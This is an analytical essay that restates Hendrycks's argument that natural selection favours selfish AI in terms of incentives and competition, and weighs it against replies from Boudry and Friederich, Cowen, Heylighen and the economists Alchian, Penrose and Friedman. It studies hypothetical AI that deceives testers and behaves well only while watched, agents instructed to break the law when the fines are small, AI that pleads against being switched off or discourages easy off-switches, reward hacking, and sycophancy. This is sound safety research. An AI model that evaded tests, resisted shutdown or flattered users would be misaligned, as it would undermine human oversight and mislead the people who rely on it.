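# Restating Darwinian arguments about AI risk as arguments about competition and incentives

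## Selection and incentives as explanations of where AI is heading

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often borrow from evolutionary biology. They argue that competition among companies and armed forces causes some AI systems to spread and others to be dropped. The systems that remain will be good at spreading, whether or not they are good for people. Other writers think the biology adds little, because anyone who knows what customers want and what firms and governments gain by supplying it already knows most of what there is to know about where AI is heading.

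An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own, and its constraints are the rules it must follow while doing so. The Darwinian claim is that less constrained agents will outcompete constrained ones. Restated in terms of incentives, the claim is that firms will buy less constrained agents when the earnings from them outweigh the resulting fines and lost trust.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) illustrates the Darwinian argument with companies that give their agents different rules. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits. He argues that the agent with the looser rule will generally do better because it has more options. It may seldom break the law, but it can when doing so is profitable.

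Both versions include fines. In Hendrycks's version, the comparison of fines with profits is part of the agent's instructions. In the economic version, whoever buys the agent makes that comparison and also considers the cost of lost trust. Someone reasoning from fines and trust would expect looser agents to win where penalties are small and cheating is hard to detect, and to lose elsewhere. Someone who knew only the slogan about outcompeting would expect them to win everywhere.

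The economic version can also miss cases where a trait spreads without anyone choosing it. Suppose firms never compare agents, and each keeps the one it first installed. Firms whose agents happen to cut corners profitably grow and open new branches, each with a copy of the same agent. After some years, agents that cut corners do most of the work, though no manager chose them for that reason. The Darwinian version fits this case. The economic version, read strictly, does not, because it attributes the spread of these agents to firms' choices.

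Darwinian descriptions of machines are nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" did among machines what natural selection did in nature.

### Natural selection in the minimal sense

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this version perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, had it:

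1. The members of a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability).

Natural selection in the minimal sense is the change that occurs in a population when its members vary, copies resemble their originals, and some variants are copied more often than others. Soup recipes meet these conditions because versions differ, each cook's copy resembles the version she copied, and friends ask for some versions more often than others.

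Lewontin pointed out that the conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural inheritance would serve as well as genes. They also don't include any reason why some kinds leave more descendants. They don't even require competition for scarce resources. His example is two strains of bacteria that have more broth than they can use and differ only in how fast they divide. If one divides every twenty minutes and the other every thirty, then after three hours a single cell of the faster strain will have become 512 cells, and a single cell of the slower strain 64. The faster strain will have gone from half of the population to almost nine tenths without slowing the other strain's growth.

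For AI, Hendrycks replaces heritability with what he calls retention, which requires only that each new system resemble earlier ones in some way. Even systems trained from scratch meet this condition, because developers reuse architectures and datasets that worked before. He also notes that the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes in a population, does not refer to biology.

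Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which an AI system propagates, which in practice means how much people copy, deploy or imitate the system or its design relative to others. A song that bands play at every wedding is fitter in this sense than a better song that nobody knows. Saying that fitter AI spreads is therefore close to a truism. The informative part of any Darwinian argument about AI is its claim about which traits make a system fit, and Hendrycks's list of these traits is mixed. Usefulness raises fitness because people adopt useful products, but merely seeming useful raises it too.

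### Blind selection and domestication

Lewontin's conditions hold whether a drought or a dog breeder determines which variants leave offspring. Boudry and Friederich, who reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, think the difference between these two kinds of selection matters most for predicting what future AI will be like.

In blind selection, no one who foresees the result decides which variants spread. A gardener who mows every Saturday cuts the tall dandelions before they seed, and after enough summers she has a lawn of short dandelions that she neither planned nor wanted. In domestication, people control which variants reproduce, as when a breeder lets only her gentlest dogs have puppies.

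Boudry and Friederich explain that blind selection in nature tends to produce selfish creatures, because an animal that preserves itself and gathers resources will leave more offspring in almost any circumstances. Under domestication, the traits selected depend on what the breeder wants. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, in part by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding, but they have also bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe", since an army that selected AI systems for lethality would also be domesticating them.

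Domestication comes in degrees. Biologists often regard house cats as incompletely domesticated because most choose their own mates. The market for AI is also only partly directed. Buyers choose each system and usually know what they want it for, but no buyer decides what the whole population of AI systems will look like in ten years. Whether that makes the process blind depends on how much buyers, developers and regulators foresee, and on whether they can act on it.

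### Incentive explanations and filter explanations

An incentive explanation explains an outcome by what identifiable actors want, believe and can gain from each choice. For example, a café stays open late on Fridays because its owner expects the late customers to bring in more than the extra wages cost. A filter explanation explains a pattern by what disappeared or failed to spread, regardless of what anyone intended. For example, the oldest houses in a town are sturdy largely because the flimsy ones built at the same time have fallen down.

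In *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1994), the philosopher Robert Nozick draws a related distinction between two ways a pattern that looks designed can arise without anyone intending it. A filter may eliminate everything that does not fit the pattern, or each part may adjust to its local conditions, changing the conditions for its neighbors, until the adjustments add up to the pattern. His examples include the traits of organisms and the economist's account of market equilibrium. An unintended outcome therefore does not prove that a filter was at work, because people who respond sensibly to incentives often produce unintended outcomes too.

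Each kind of process can also contribute to the other. Nozick observes that when some people adjust their behavior, the resulting pattern may act as a filter on others. If diners prefer to eat at ten, for example, a restaurant that closes at eight may go out of business. Nozick also imagines an extreme case in which a pattern arises at random in some societies, and a filter that has no explanation in terms of individuals eliminates every society without it. Incentives could not then explain why all the surviving societies have the pattern.

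### Why the wording matters to each side

Defenders of selection language value it because it reveals results that no one planned. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he does not separate natural from artificial selection because the people nominally in charge of AI choose under competitive pressure. They mostly choose what keeps them competitive, even where they would prefer something safer. He concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. The language also shifts attention from the single laboratory to the whole population of AI systems. One developer may build a considerate agent, but if others build less considerate agents that spread faster, the population still changes, even if no one meant any harm. Hendrycks also hopes to predict some basic traits of future AI without knowing how engineers will build it, much as astronomers predicted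 eclipses before they fully understood gravity.

Critics reply that selection language hides the people who decide. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could describe cocker spaniel genes as cleverly manipulating breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears and fluffy fur. They consider this description misleading, though not strictly wrong, because everyone can see that breeders like cute dogs. Talk of selfish replicators (things that get themselves copied) helps mainly when no intentional agent does the selecting. When they wrote, with GPT-4 as their example of a current system, they judged that people fully controlled which AI systems reached the market. They accuse Hendrycks of shifting the meaning of selection, because he shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions and then expects from it the selfishness typical of blind selection.

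Boudry and Friederich are closer to Hendrycks than their dispute over words suggests. They grant that market competition can produce outcomes that none of the competitors intended. They also agree with Hendrycks about why AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. Hendrycks proposes regulation and other institutions as countermeasures, which people would have to decide on.

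### What it would mean to lose something

An incentive restatement is a Darwinian argument rewritten solely in terms of demand, gains, costs and decisions by firms, states and users. It loses something if it omits a cause, prediction or remedy in the original.

The lawn example shows all three losses. Saying that the gardener mows because she likes a neat lawn is accurate, but it omits the cause of the short dandelions, which is that height runs in dandelion families and the mower spares the short ones. It also omits the prediction that short dandelions will keep becoming more common even if her wishes don't change. And it omits the remedy, which is to dig the dandelions out, since mowing more often only helps the short ones. She could add that height runs in families, but she would then be describing selection again.

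The spaniel example loses nothing when restated in terms of incentives. Breeders want floppy ears, know that puppies take after their parents, and choose the parents accordingly. Heredity matters as much here as it does on the lawn, but the breeders know about it and use it, while the gardener is unaware of it. Both versions of the spaniel example lead to the same prediction about ears and the same remedy, which is to persuade the breeders.

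Restating a Darwinian argument in terms of incentives could keep every cause, prediction and remedy and still leave readers less alert to a danger that the Darwinian wording made vivid. Similarly, a patient may be more frightened to hear that ten in a hundred people die in an operation than that ninety in a hundred survive, though the information is the same. Losing that alertness would matter, but only evidence about what people notice could establish that it happens, and a well-placed warning might repair it. It is a weaker loss than leaving out a cause, which vivid writing cannot replace.

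### Four questions for any case

Whether a restatement loses anything depends on the facts of the case, and four questions bring out the facts that matter:

1. Who or what does the sorting?
2. Did anyone foresee the result, and did anyone want it?
3. Do the losers vanish, or do they change?
4. What would have altered the outcome?

Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples of evolution outside biology, can be used to test the restatement. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated the market. By his account, it became slow, unstable and incompatible with many websites, people stopped using it, and Microsoft released the final version in 2022.

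Users selected among browsers through their individual downloads. Google presumably wanted Chrome to win, while a user who switched was trying to get away from broken pages and had no view on the future of Internet Explorer. The difference between foreseeing a result and wanting it can be clearer in a multipolar trap, where several actors each do what is best for themselves and end up with a result they all like less, even if they all saw it coming. Some people may also foresee a result that others do not. Nozick describes institutions whose designers arrange the incentives to produce a certain pattern, which the designers can see but the people inside the institution cannot.

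Whether the losers of a competition disappear or adapt depends on whether one counts products or companies. Competition eliminated Internet Explorer, but Microsoft adapted by imitating its rival, building its newer browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Anyone making a selection argument about AI likewise has to specify whether the population consists of models, designs or firms, because a firm can outlive every model it has released.

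The hardest question is what would have changed the outcome, since answering it means reasoning about something that did not happen. Hendrycks mentions that Microsoft protected Internet Explorer for a time by preventing users from removing it and requiring it for access to certain websites. Such measures restrict users' choices without fixing the browser's faults, whereas fixing those faults would have changed which browser users wanted. Both remedies are easy to describe in terms of incentives, and both would also have changed the browser's fitness.

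## Hendrycks's argument that selection favors selfish AI, restated premise by premise

Internet Explorer lost to a rival that users liked better, and neither browser became selfish along the way. To get from competition among products to selfish AI, Hendrycks needs more than Lewontin's three conditions. He sums up his case in two claims: evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behavior, and natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. With the conditions written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

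1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some agents will spread more than others.
4. Selfish traits help an agent to spread.
5. Competition will outweigh people's deliberate attempts to select for other traits.
6. So the most influential AI agents will be selfish.

In the paper, Hendrycks writes that evolutionary forces "could" make the most influential agents selfish, but in a set of lecture slides he claims outright that advanced AI will be selfish because natural selection will dominate.

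The paper already contains a good deal of economic language. Hendrycks writes that natural selection "creates incentives for AI agents to act against human interests", and he explains fitness partly by demand, since products that more people want spread further and faster. But "incentives" is a loose term here, because selection can work without them. Cacti that store water survive a drought and the others die, though no cactus has a reason to store it. If there is an incentive in the case of AI, somebody must have it, and the obvious candidates are the developers who build agents, the companies that buy them and the states that arm themselves with them. Restating a premise in terms of incentives therefore means identifying who has the incentive and asking what evidence would show that they behave as the argument requires.

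### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks defines selfishness as behavior that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others. The behavior doesn't have to be intentional. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mother ready to mate again. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions, whether or not lions understand why. The definition also covers favoritism toward similar agents, which is why the slides explain "selfish" as "egoistic+nepotistic". A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish in this sense because it protects relatives that share much of its genetic information.

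The definition covers many kinds of AI. An appendix to the paper lists AI that pretends to be good until it has enough power to pursue its actual goals, AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless, AI that pleads with people not to turn it off, AI so charming or funny that people grow attached to it, and AI that helps build systems so complicated that only AI can run them. Hendrycks says that many of these examples are not the work of AI alone. If a manager buys payroll software and then dismisses two clerks, the software is selfish by this definition, even though everything that happened follows from what the manager wanted.

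If cheap automation such as payroll software counts as selfish, then selfish traits do help AI spread, because companies buy cheap automation. But the paper's alarming conclusion is about agents that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. The spread of payroll software is not by itself a reason to expect such agents.

### Variety, resemblance and unequal spread

Hendrycks expects many different agents partly because customers differ. Armies will want agents for defense, companies will want agents that make money, and individuals will adapt a general assistant to their own needs. In economic terms, developers can earn money by serving these different needs. The relevant evidence is how many developers sell capable agents and how much buyers modify them. Hendrycks also describes a scenario in which a laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to make human-level AI and sells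 it at so reasonable a price that others see little point in developing their own. The price prevents variety from appearing, and the good intentions of OpenMind's researchers shape most or all advanced AI. He considers this scenario highly improbable.

Counting agents can also overstate how much they vary. If ten thousand companies rent the same model and give it different instructions, the agents differ almost only in those instructions. All ten thousand would share any disposition the model acquired in training, so competition among the companies could not make that disposition more or less common.

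Successive AI systems resemble each other because developers reuse what worked, which costs less than starting afresh. Nobody disputes this in general, but the argument needs the troublesome traits to carry over from one version to the next. Boudry and Friederich give some reasons for doubt. Companies borrow ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier products, so lines of descent mix, and engineers who partly understand a system can redesign it in large leaps. Boudry's popular account of their argument adds that when chatbots encourage suicide, or try to talk journalists into leaving their spouses, companies hurry to stamp out the behavior. Animals cannot remove unwanted traits from their offspring in this way. Testing the premise would require a record of which bad traits persisted after developers had found them, and which ones developers never looked for.

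The easiest premise to restate in terms of competition is that some agents spread more than others. Buyers prefer one product, its maker keeps improving it, and rivals imitate it, as other platforms imitated TikTok's short clips. We could check this with sales figures. The restatement loses none of the premise's meaning, but it doesn't yet establish which traits sell.

### An agent that breaks the law when it pays

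The claim that selfish traits sell rests largely on comparing an agent with the rule "never break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught". Suppose breaking the law on a job earns a firm $8,000 and the fine is $50,000. A firm that cares only about its average profit will multiply the fine by the chance of detection and compare the result with the gain.

| Chance of detection | Gain from breaking the rule | Expected fine | Average result |
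|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| 16% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 20% | 8 | 10 | −2 |

The firm adopts the looser agent at a 10 percent chance of detection but not at 20 percent. In general, breaking the rule pays when the gain is greater than *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the fine.

Regulators could change the firm's decision without catching more offenders. With a 10 percent chance of detection, a fine of 90 would raise the expected cost to 9, which is more than the gain. A fine of 50 would have the same effect if discovery also drove away customers worth 40. But a firm with only 20 in assets cannot pay a fine of 50. Because it can lose at most 20, its expected loss is only 4 even at a 20 percent chance of detection, so it will adopt an agent that a richer firm would refuse.

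Hendrycks could reply with his point about having more options. The looser instruction he describes lets the agent risk getting caught only if the fines do not exceed the profits. An agent that followed this instruction perfectly would break the rule where the chance of detection was 10 percent and obey it where the chance was 20 percent. It would never do worse than its strict competitor and would sometimes do better.

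The reply works if the agent judges the odds well and costs nothing extra to own. Suppose there are a hundred jobs, half with a 10 percent chance of detection and half with a 20 percent chance. An agent that judges the odds perfectly breaks the rule on the fifty safer jobs and gains 150 on average. An agent that cannot tell the jobs apart, and knows only that the chance averages 15 percent, breaks the rule on all hundred. It gains 150 on the safer jobs and loses 100 on the others, which leaves 50. If customers hear about the instruction and take away business worth 60, a firm with this second agent would have done better with the strict one. Its owner may also wonder whether an agent allowed to cheat regulators will cheat others too.

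The looser agent's success depends on detection, penalties and demand, whether managers calculate or merely guess. Some managers will guess that cheating is profitable and others that it isn't, and those who happen to be right will tend to prosper. Hendrycks includes the condition about detection in his own summary of the paper, where he writes that people will copy the AI that looks most successful, even if it uses harmful or illegal methods, as long as they do not detect the bad behavior.

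Imitation can nevertheless spread an agent that loses money on average. Suppose that each firm does one such job a year and that the chance of detection is 20 percent. After five years, about a third of the firms that broke the rule every time will never have paid a fine (0.8 to the fifth power is about 0.33). Each of these firms will have earned 40 more than a law-abiding rival. If the business press writes about them and ignores the rest, other managers will conclude that the looser agent is more profitable. An explanation based on incentives can cover this case, because it includes what people believe as well as what they stand to gain. But an economist who looked only at the averages would expect the looser agent to fail.

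The other selfish traits on Hendrycks's list depend on different facts about buyers. An AI that only appears useful will sell if buyers cannot check its work, so the relevant evidence is how often buyers discover the problem and whether they then switch. An AI that a company's daily operations depend on will outlast one that the company can easily turn off. Economists would call the difficulty of replacing it a switching cost, and a company may keep a supplier it resents for years to avoid that cost. If power-seeking AIs sell, it is because an agent with more money and influence gets more done for its owner. Buyers would have to find the extra results worth the extra access, and they may not.

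### Competition against deliberate choice

The premise that competition outweighs deliberate selection is the one that makes human preferences seem irrelevant. Hendrycks illustrates it in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, an opinion piece for TIME, through a series of decisions by one chief executive, who acquires an AI assistant and has it draft emails and suggest purchases. It becomes much better at this than the employees, so it gets "promoted". In the paper, Hendrycks takes the process further. People stop checking the AI's work after months without a correction, give it vaguer assignments, and eventually give it access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose out to those that adopt them.

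Each step in this story has an ordinary reason. An executive hands over a task when the AI does it better for the money, and holds back when a mistake would be too expensive. Waiting becomes more expensive once competitors have handed over the task. Testing the rewritten premise would mean finding out how much business a cautious company loses, and whether mistakes are discovered while it can still take the task back.

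Hendrycks cites the history of chess programs as evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. It could also master games other than chess, but people could no longer follow how it chose its moves. Hendrycks concludes that the desire for performance has been outweighing the economic incentives for safety. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but not that they did so against their own wishes, since many of them may simply have cared more about performance. It is also weak evidence about selfishness, because AlphaZero, though hard to inspect, has no goals beyond the board games it plays.

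One version of the argument is about states and does not involve buyers. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* imagines two countries that AI runs and where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to pleasing its people. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger, might take over the first, and might eventually dispense with its own people too. The popular account of Boudry and Friederich contains a partial reply, which is that even hostile governments do not want AI that could turn against its makers. This is a good reason to doubt that a government would build such AI on purpose, but it does not help once AI runs both countries, because the stronger one then wins whether or not any person wanted it to. An explanation based on incentives would have to start earlier,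 with why governments handed over so much to AI and whether they could have taken it back.

The rewritten premises support the conclusion that the most widely used agents will break rules, deceive people or resist being switched off where such behavior benefits the buyer or escapes the buyer's notice, and where penalties and lost customers do not make it too expensive. A reader could accept this and still think that few markets meet these conditions.

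### Dogs and the two senses of selection

The charge by Boudry and Friederich that the argument shifts between two senses of selection does not depend on any economics. It is easiest to see when the argument is three lines long:

- AI development is a case of natural selection.
- Natural selection tends to produce selfishness.
- So AI development will tend to produce selfishness.

The first line is true if natural selection means only Lewontin's conditions. The second line is true of blind selection but false of selection in this minimal sense, which includes breeding obedient dogs. Boudry and Friederich think that whether breeding counts as natural selection is only a question of wording, as long as the term keeps one meaning throughout. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expected the opposite of what Hendrycks fears. Domingos thought that learning systems that did not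 do what people want would soon die out, while those even slightly better at serving people would multiply.

Dogs may even be a hard case for breeders. In his popular account of his work with Friederich, Boudry observes that thousands of years of breeding have not fully removed wolf traits from dogs. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle at slaughter, because blind natural selection shaped their ancestors before people bred them. AI has no such ancestors, so something would have to make it selfish in the first place.

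Boudry and Friederich recall that in *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin led readers from "methodical" selection by breeders to natural selection through an intermediate case, which he called unconscious selection. It occurs when people favor certain animals without planning to change the breed. A shepherd who feeds his best dog through a hard winter and lets the others go hungry only wants a good dog in the spring. AI buyers resemble this shepherd more than they resemble a methodical breeder. They still choose according to their wishes, so there is no general reason to expect the selfishness that natural selection would produce. But only the wishes that bear on the purchase affect their choices, so a trait that they don't notice, or one that hurts only other people, can spread along with the traits they wanted.

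The "don't get caught" agent, for example, is thoroughly domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because a firm wanted it, chose it and decides how many copies to run. The firm did not consult the people the agent cheats. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that domesticated AI can be dangerous. Their objection removes the reason for expecting selfish AI everywhere, but not the economic reasons for expecting harmful AI in particular markets.

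### Agents that hide what testers look for

Hendrycks anticipated the objection based on breeding. He argues that people select AI under competitive pressure, and his appendix gives reasons why artificial selection would fail even where people tried it. A developer who selects against selfishness may end up with a less successful agent, while other people go on building selfish ones. After release it may be too late to select, because people will depend on the agents, much as it is now too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one. He adds that anyone who thinks natural selection is negligible must argue either that it won't occur or that it will be weak, because AI adapts slowly, few different agents exist and they hardly compete.

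His point about rival developers assumes that selfish agents sell better, which is the claim in dispute. If buyers avoid them, the developer who gets rid of selfishness gains customers. His point about dependence is stronger because it can be restated directly as a point about switching costs, and it applies to a harmful agent however the agent became harmful.

Hendrycks's most difficult case is agents that behave well only while someone is watching. He cites Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how an engine ran during an emissions test, so its cars passed but polluted on the road. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who noted that predatory people usually restrain themselves when others would punish them. Punishment has therefore changed their behavior without removing their inclinations from the population. An AI that could recognize a test might likewise pass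 it and act differently after release. If a few agents in a large population can do this, people will be less likely to turn them off, and the deceptive trait will become more common.

Boudry and Friederich reply that this is nearly circular. An agent that hides its selfishness to survive a test must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations of AI, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. They allow that deceptive AI might cause a catastrophe in some other way, and that it would then be little comfort that natural selection was not the cause.

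The answer succeeds against agents that conceal their selfishness on purpose, but testers can also miss faults that agents aren't deliberately hiding. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate agents cut corners because of accidents in their training, and testers detect and discard 60 of them. Of the 940 agents that remain, 40 cut corners, all in ways the tests miss. Testing has reduced the share of corner-cutters from 10 percent to about 4 percent, and testing alone would never increase it.

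Now suppose the corner-cutters finish sooner, so in each round buyers copy them one and a half times as often as the other agents. They start at 40 against 900, and after eight rounds they are the majority. This can happen even if the agents have no desires and their designers don't intend it.

Within eight rounds, somebody may devise a better test, or a customer may trace an expensive failure back to a skipped step, and then the process stops. Boudry and Friederich expect such responses, while Hendrycks expects them to come too late or not to work. Who is right depends on how quickly testers improve and how profitable the undetected fault is in the meantime, and we can't work out either from a definition of selection.

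### A request for a model, and a prediction of servility

The economist Tyler Cowen wanted to see premises like these in a formal model. In April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he wrote that he did not understand why Hendrycks, whose probability of doom he gave as above 80 percent, saw so much force in a verbal argument. He asked why no one should build a model for AI when evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. One of the two simple assumptions he wanted it to include was that people, at least in the early days, will use and recommend the AI that pleases them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He granted that some people might opt for ruthless agents, but said he does not look for ruthlessness in research assistants and suspected that the answer would vary with the context.

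The other assumption was that people can apply principal-agent contracts to AI. In these contracts, one party, the principal, gets another, the agent, to work well without constant supervision. For example, a landowner who cannot watch a tenant may charge a fixed rent and let him keep the harvest. A tenant who doesn't mind risk will then work as hard as the harvest justifies, since he keeps everything extra he grows. A tenant who dislikes risk will want to share the harvest with the landowner instead, and he will work less because he keeps only part of it. Cowen reasoned that people might similarly get an ideal result from AI that is neutral toward risk, and some shirking from AI that dislikes it. If AI shirked altogether, people might stop investing in it, and selection would then work against AI that shirks.

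The request is reasonable, and the example of the fine is a small piece of such a model. It also shows a limit to the assumption about pleasing users, since a firm will be pleased with an agent that never gets caught. Contracts are limited in a different way, because they can reward only what the principal can measure and must offer something the agent wants. For AI, the nearest thing to wages is the reward it receives in training, and Hendrycks discusses how that goes wrong. In a boat-racing game, an AI that scored points for hitting targets learned to circle past the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set itself on fire and never finished the course, but still outscored the boats that did. Cowen complained that the paper's discussion of incentives relied mostly on two odd anecdotes, though the boat race makes the same point as both. One anecdote is about a dog that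 pushed children into the Seine so that people would reward it for rescuing them. The other, which Cowen thinks is probably false, is about a bounty on cobras.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) predicts how AI will behave from what users demand. Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that living things have values of their own because they must constantly keep themselves going, and natural selection eliminated those that failed. AI produces answers for other people and does nothing to maintain itself, so it would stop if its electricity failed. Users select AI for its usefulness, and training on human feedback speeds up the selection. He therefore expects AI to be submissive or sycophantic, pleasing its users instead of trying to control them. He thinks this can do harm, and he points to people who became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves,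 after chatbots encouraged their unhealthy beliefs.

Like Heylighen, Hendrycks predicts sycophancy. In his discussion of AI that only appears useful, he describes it as a likely result of rewarding AI for what people believe to be right. The two disagree about whether to call it selfish. Hendrycks's definition ignores motives, so a flatterer that spreads at its users' expense is selfish. Heylighen takes selfishness to mean caring about one's own survival, and under that definition a flatterer is closer to selfless.

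Hendrycks and Heylighen disagree about power. Heylighen sees nothing in users' demands or in training that would make AI want it. He also doubts that a machine could work out from a goal alone that it ought to seize resources, because there are far too many possible courses of action to search. But training could teach a machine to seek resources without this reasoning. If agents with more money and access finish more tasks, then rewarding finished tasks could teach them to seek both. Heylighen's view fits a chatbot that sits idle between questions better than it fits the agents in Hendrycks's story, which have a bank account, the power to hire staff and an open-ended assignment.

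### What buyers cannot see, and what they come to want

People can choose a product only for qualities that they notice, or that affect something they notice. Breeders worked for centuries without knowing how heredity operates, and Boudry and Friederich mention that new potato varieties often turned out poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again. They use this to argue that people can select without understanding what they select, and that such ignorance does not make selection blind in the way that favors selfishness. This seems right for potatoes, since being poisonous does not help a potato spread among farmers, who soon discover the poison.

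The corner-cutting agents are different because the fault that nobody sees is what makes them fast. Buyers choose them partly because they want speed and partly because they see the results of the work but not how the agent got them. Economists have long studied goods whose quality buyers can't judge. In the usual examples, however, the seller knows about the defect and profits from keeping quiet, as when a dealer sells a car with a bad gearbox, and a penalty for concealment gives him a reason to disclose it. If the developer doesn't know about the fault either, such a penalty deters nobody, so someone needs a reason to look for the fault.

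AI that influences its own adoption poses a different problem for an incentive explanation, which starts from what buyers want, because the AI may change what they want. Hendrycks imagines AI that persuades its operators that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable, and AI that people love too much to let anyone destroy. AI that helps decide which AI gets built would have still more influence. Some of this is familiar from advertising. If a developer deliberately makes an AI companion hard to leave because it earns money from subscriptions, the developer's gain explains the design.

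But suppose the developer had no such design. It offers several versions of the companion that happen to differ in how wistfully they say goodnight. Users of the most wistful version cancel least often, and the developer keeps that version because of its renewal figures, without ever learning what caused them. By then its users really do want to keep it, but partly because of the goodnights. Explaining the companion's success by their wishes would leave out how the companion shaped those wishes. To find out what happened, one would have to know what people wanted before they had the companion, what they wanted a year later, and which version they used.

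## Firms that survive without aiming at the highest profit

The developer of the wistful companion prospers without knowing why its customers stay. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the American economist Armen Alchian argued that many businesses are in this position, and that economists can still predict what will happen to an industry. His article started a debate over whether economics needed anything from biology, or only a plain account of what businessmen want and do.

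Textbooks of the time assumed that each firm chooses whatever brings the highest profit. Alchian objected that no firm can do this when the future is uncertain, because each choice could turn out in several ways. For example, a brewer might have to choose between opening a pub in the town center, which is equally likely to earn 100 or nothing, and one by the station, which is equally likely to earn 30 or 50. The town-center pub has the higher average profit, but its profit also varies more. The brewer may well prefer one of the pubs, but neither is the profit-maximizing choice, because either could turn out to earn more than the other.

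Staying in business is easier than earning the highest possible profit. A firm that takes in more than it spends stays open, and one that keeps losing money closes, however clever or foolish the reasons for its decisions. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits", since a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors.

He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even though no traveler planned for it. If the stations were on another road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, even if every driver made the same choice.

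Wages offer a more realistic example. Suppose a town has equal numbers of hand laundries, which use six hours of labor a day, and machine laundries, which use three.

| | Hand laundry | Machine laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Costs other than labor | 30 | 60 |
| Profit when an hour of labor costs 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Profit when an hour of labor costs 12 | −2 | 4 |

When the wage rises to 12, the hand laundries start losing money. If no owner changes anything, they close one after another, and the average across laundries falls from 4.5 hours of labor to three. The closures may also push up the price of washing, which could save a few of the remaining hand laundries. An economist who interviewed the owners would hear that nobody had responded to the wage. Alchian used this kind of argument against economists who tested theories of the firm with questionnaires.

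He also warned against inferring skill from survival. The French mathematician Émile Borel had imagined two million Parisians tossing coins in pairs, once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left their games to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A company that has lasted a century may have had excellent managers, or it may be a lucky survivor among a great many companies, and we can't tell which from its age alone.

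Although Alchian did not believe that businessmen act at random, he first assumed they had no foresight, to show how much the market does without it. He then added foresight back. Managers copy whatever seems to have worked for others, such as a customary markup, and sometimes they copy badly and find something better by accident. In his account, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

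### Penrose's objection and Alchian's reply

The economist Edith Penrose criticized this scheme in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). Animals compete because they have more young than the land can feed. Firms do not breed, so Penrose thought only the desire for profit could make them compete. Alchian's extreme model left that motive out, but without it the firms in the model would have no reason to compete.

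She also thought that calling innovations chance mutations left them unexplained, whereas anyone can understand them as people's attempts to do something. Unlike a cactus, which cannot arrange for rain, people can also change their surroundings to suit themselves. The owners of hand laundries, for example, can lobby against the wage rise or persuade customers that machines ruin shirts. In a historical study of the episode, Levallois suggests that her criticism involved social and cultural values as well as analytical points.

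Alchian answered in the same journal in 1953 that he had used biology only to make his ideas clear, and that the theory did not depend on it. He is right in the laundry example, which can be explained without genes or organisms. Owners differ in how they wash, they keep to their methods, and those who lose money close, so the remaining laundries use less labor on average.

Penrose's objection is strongest on why firms compete and where new methods come from. It is weaker against the prediction about labor. Every owner may pursue profit, and half of them may still be using a method that is no longer profitable. Restating the argument as a claim that owners want profit and will therefore economize on labor predicts the right change in the average, but gives the wrong cause if no owner economized. Economists can drop the biological vocabulary without losing anything, as long as their explanation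 still includes firms closing.

### When survival supports the assumption that firms maximize

Milton Friedman went further than Alchian, arguing from the survival of firms that economists may treat them as if they maximized profit. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he compared firms to the leaves on a tree. We can predict where leaves will grow by supposing that each one seeks as much sunlight as it can get, even though leaves don't seek anything. Likewise, a manager may decide by habit or chance, but his firm prospers and expands when his decisions happen to match those of a well-informed profit maximizer, and loses resources when they don't.

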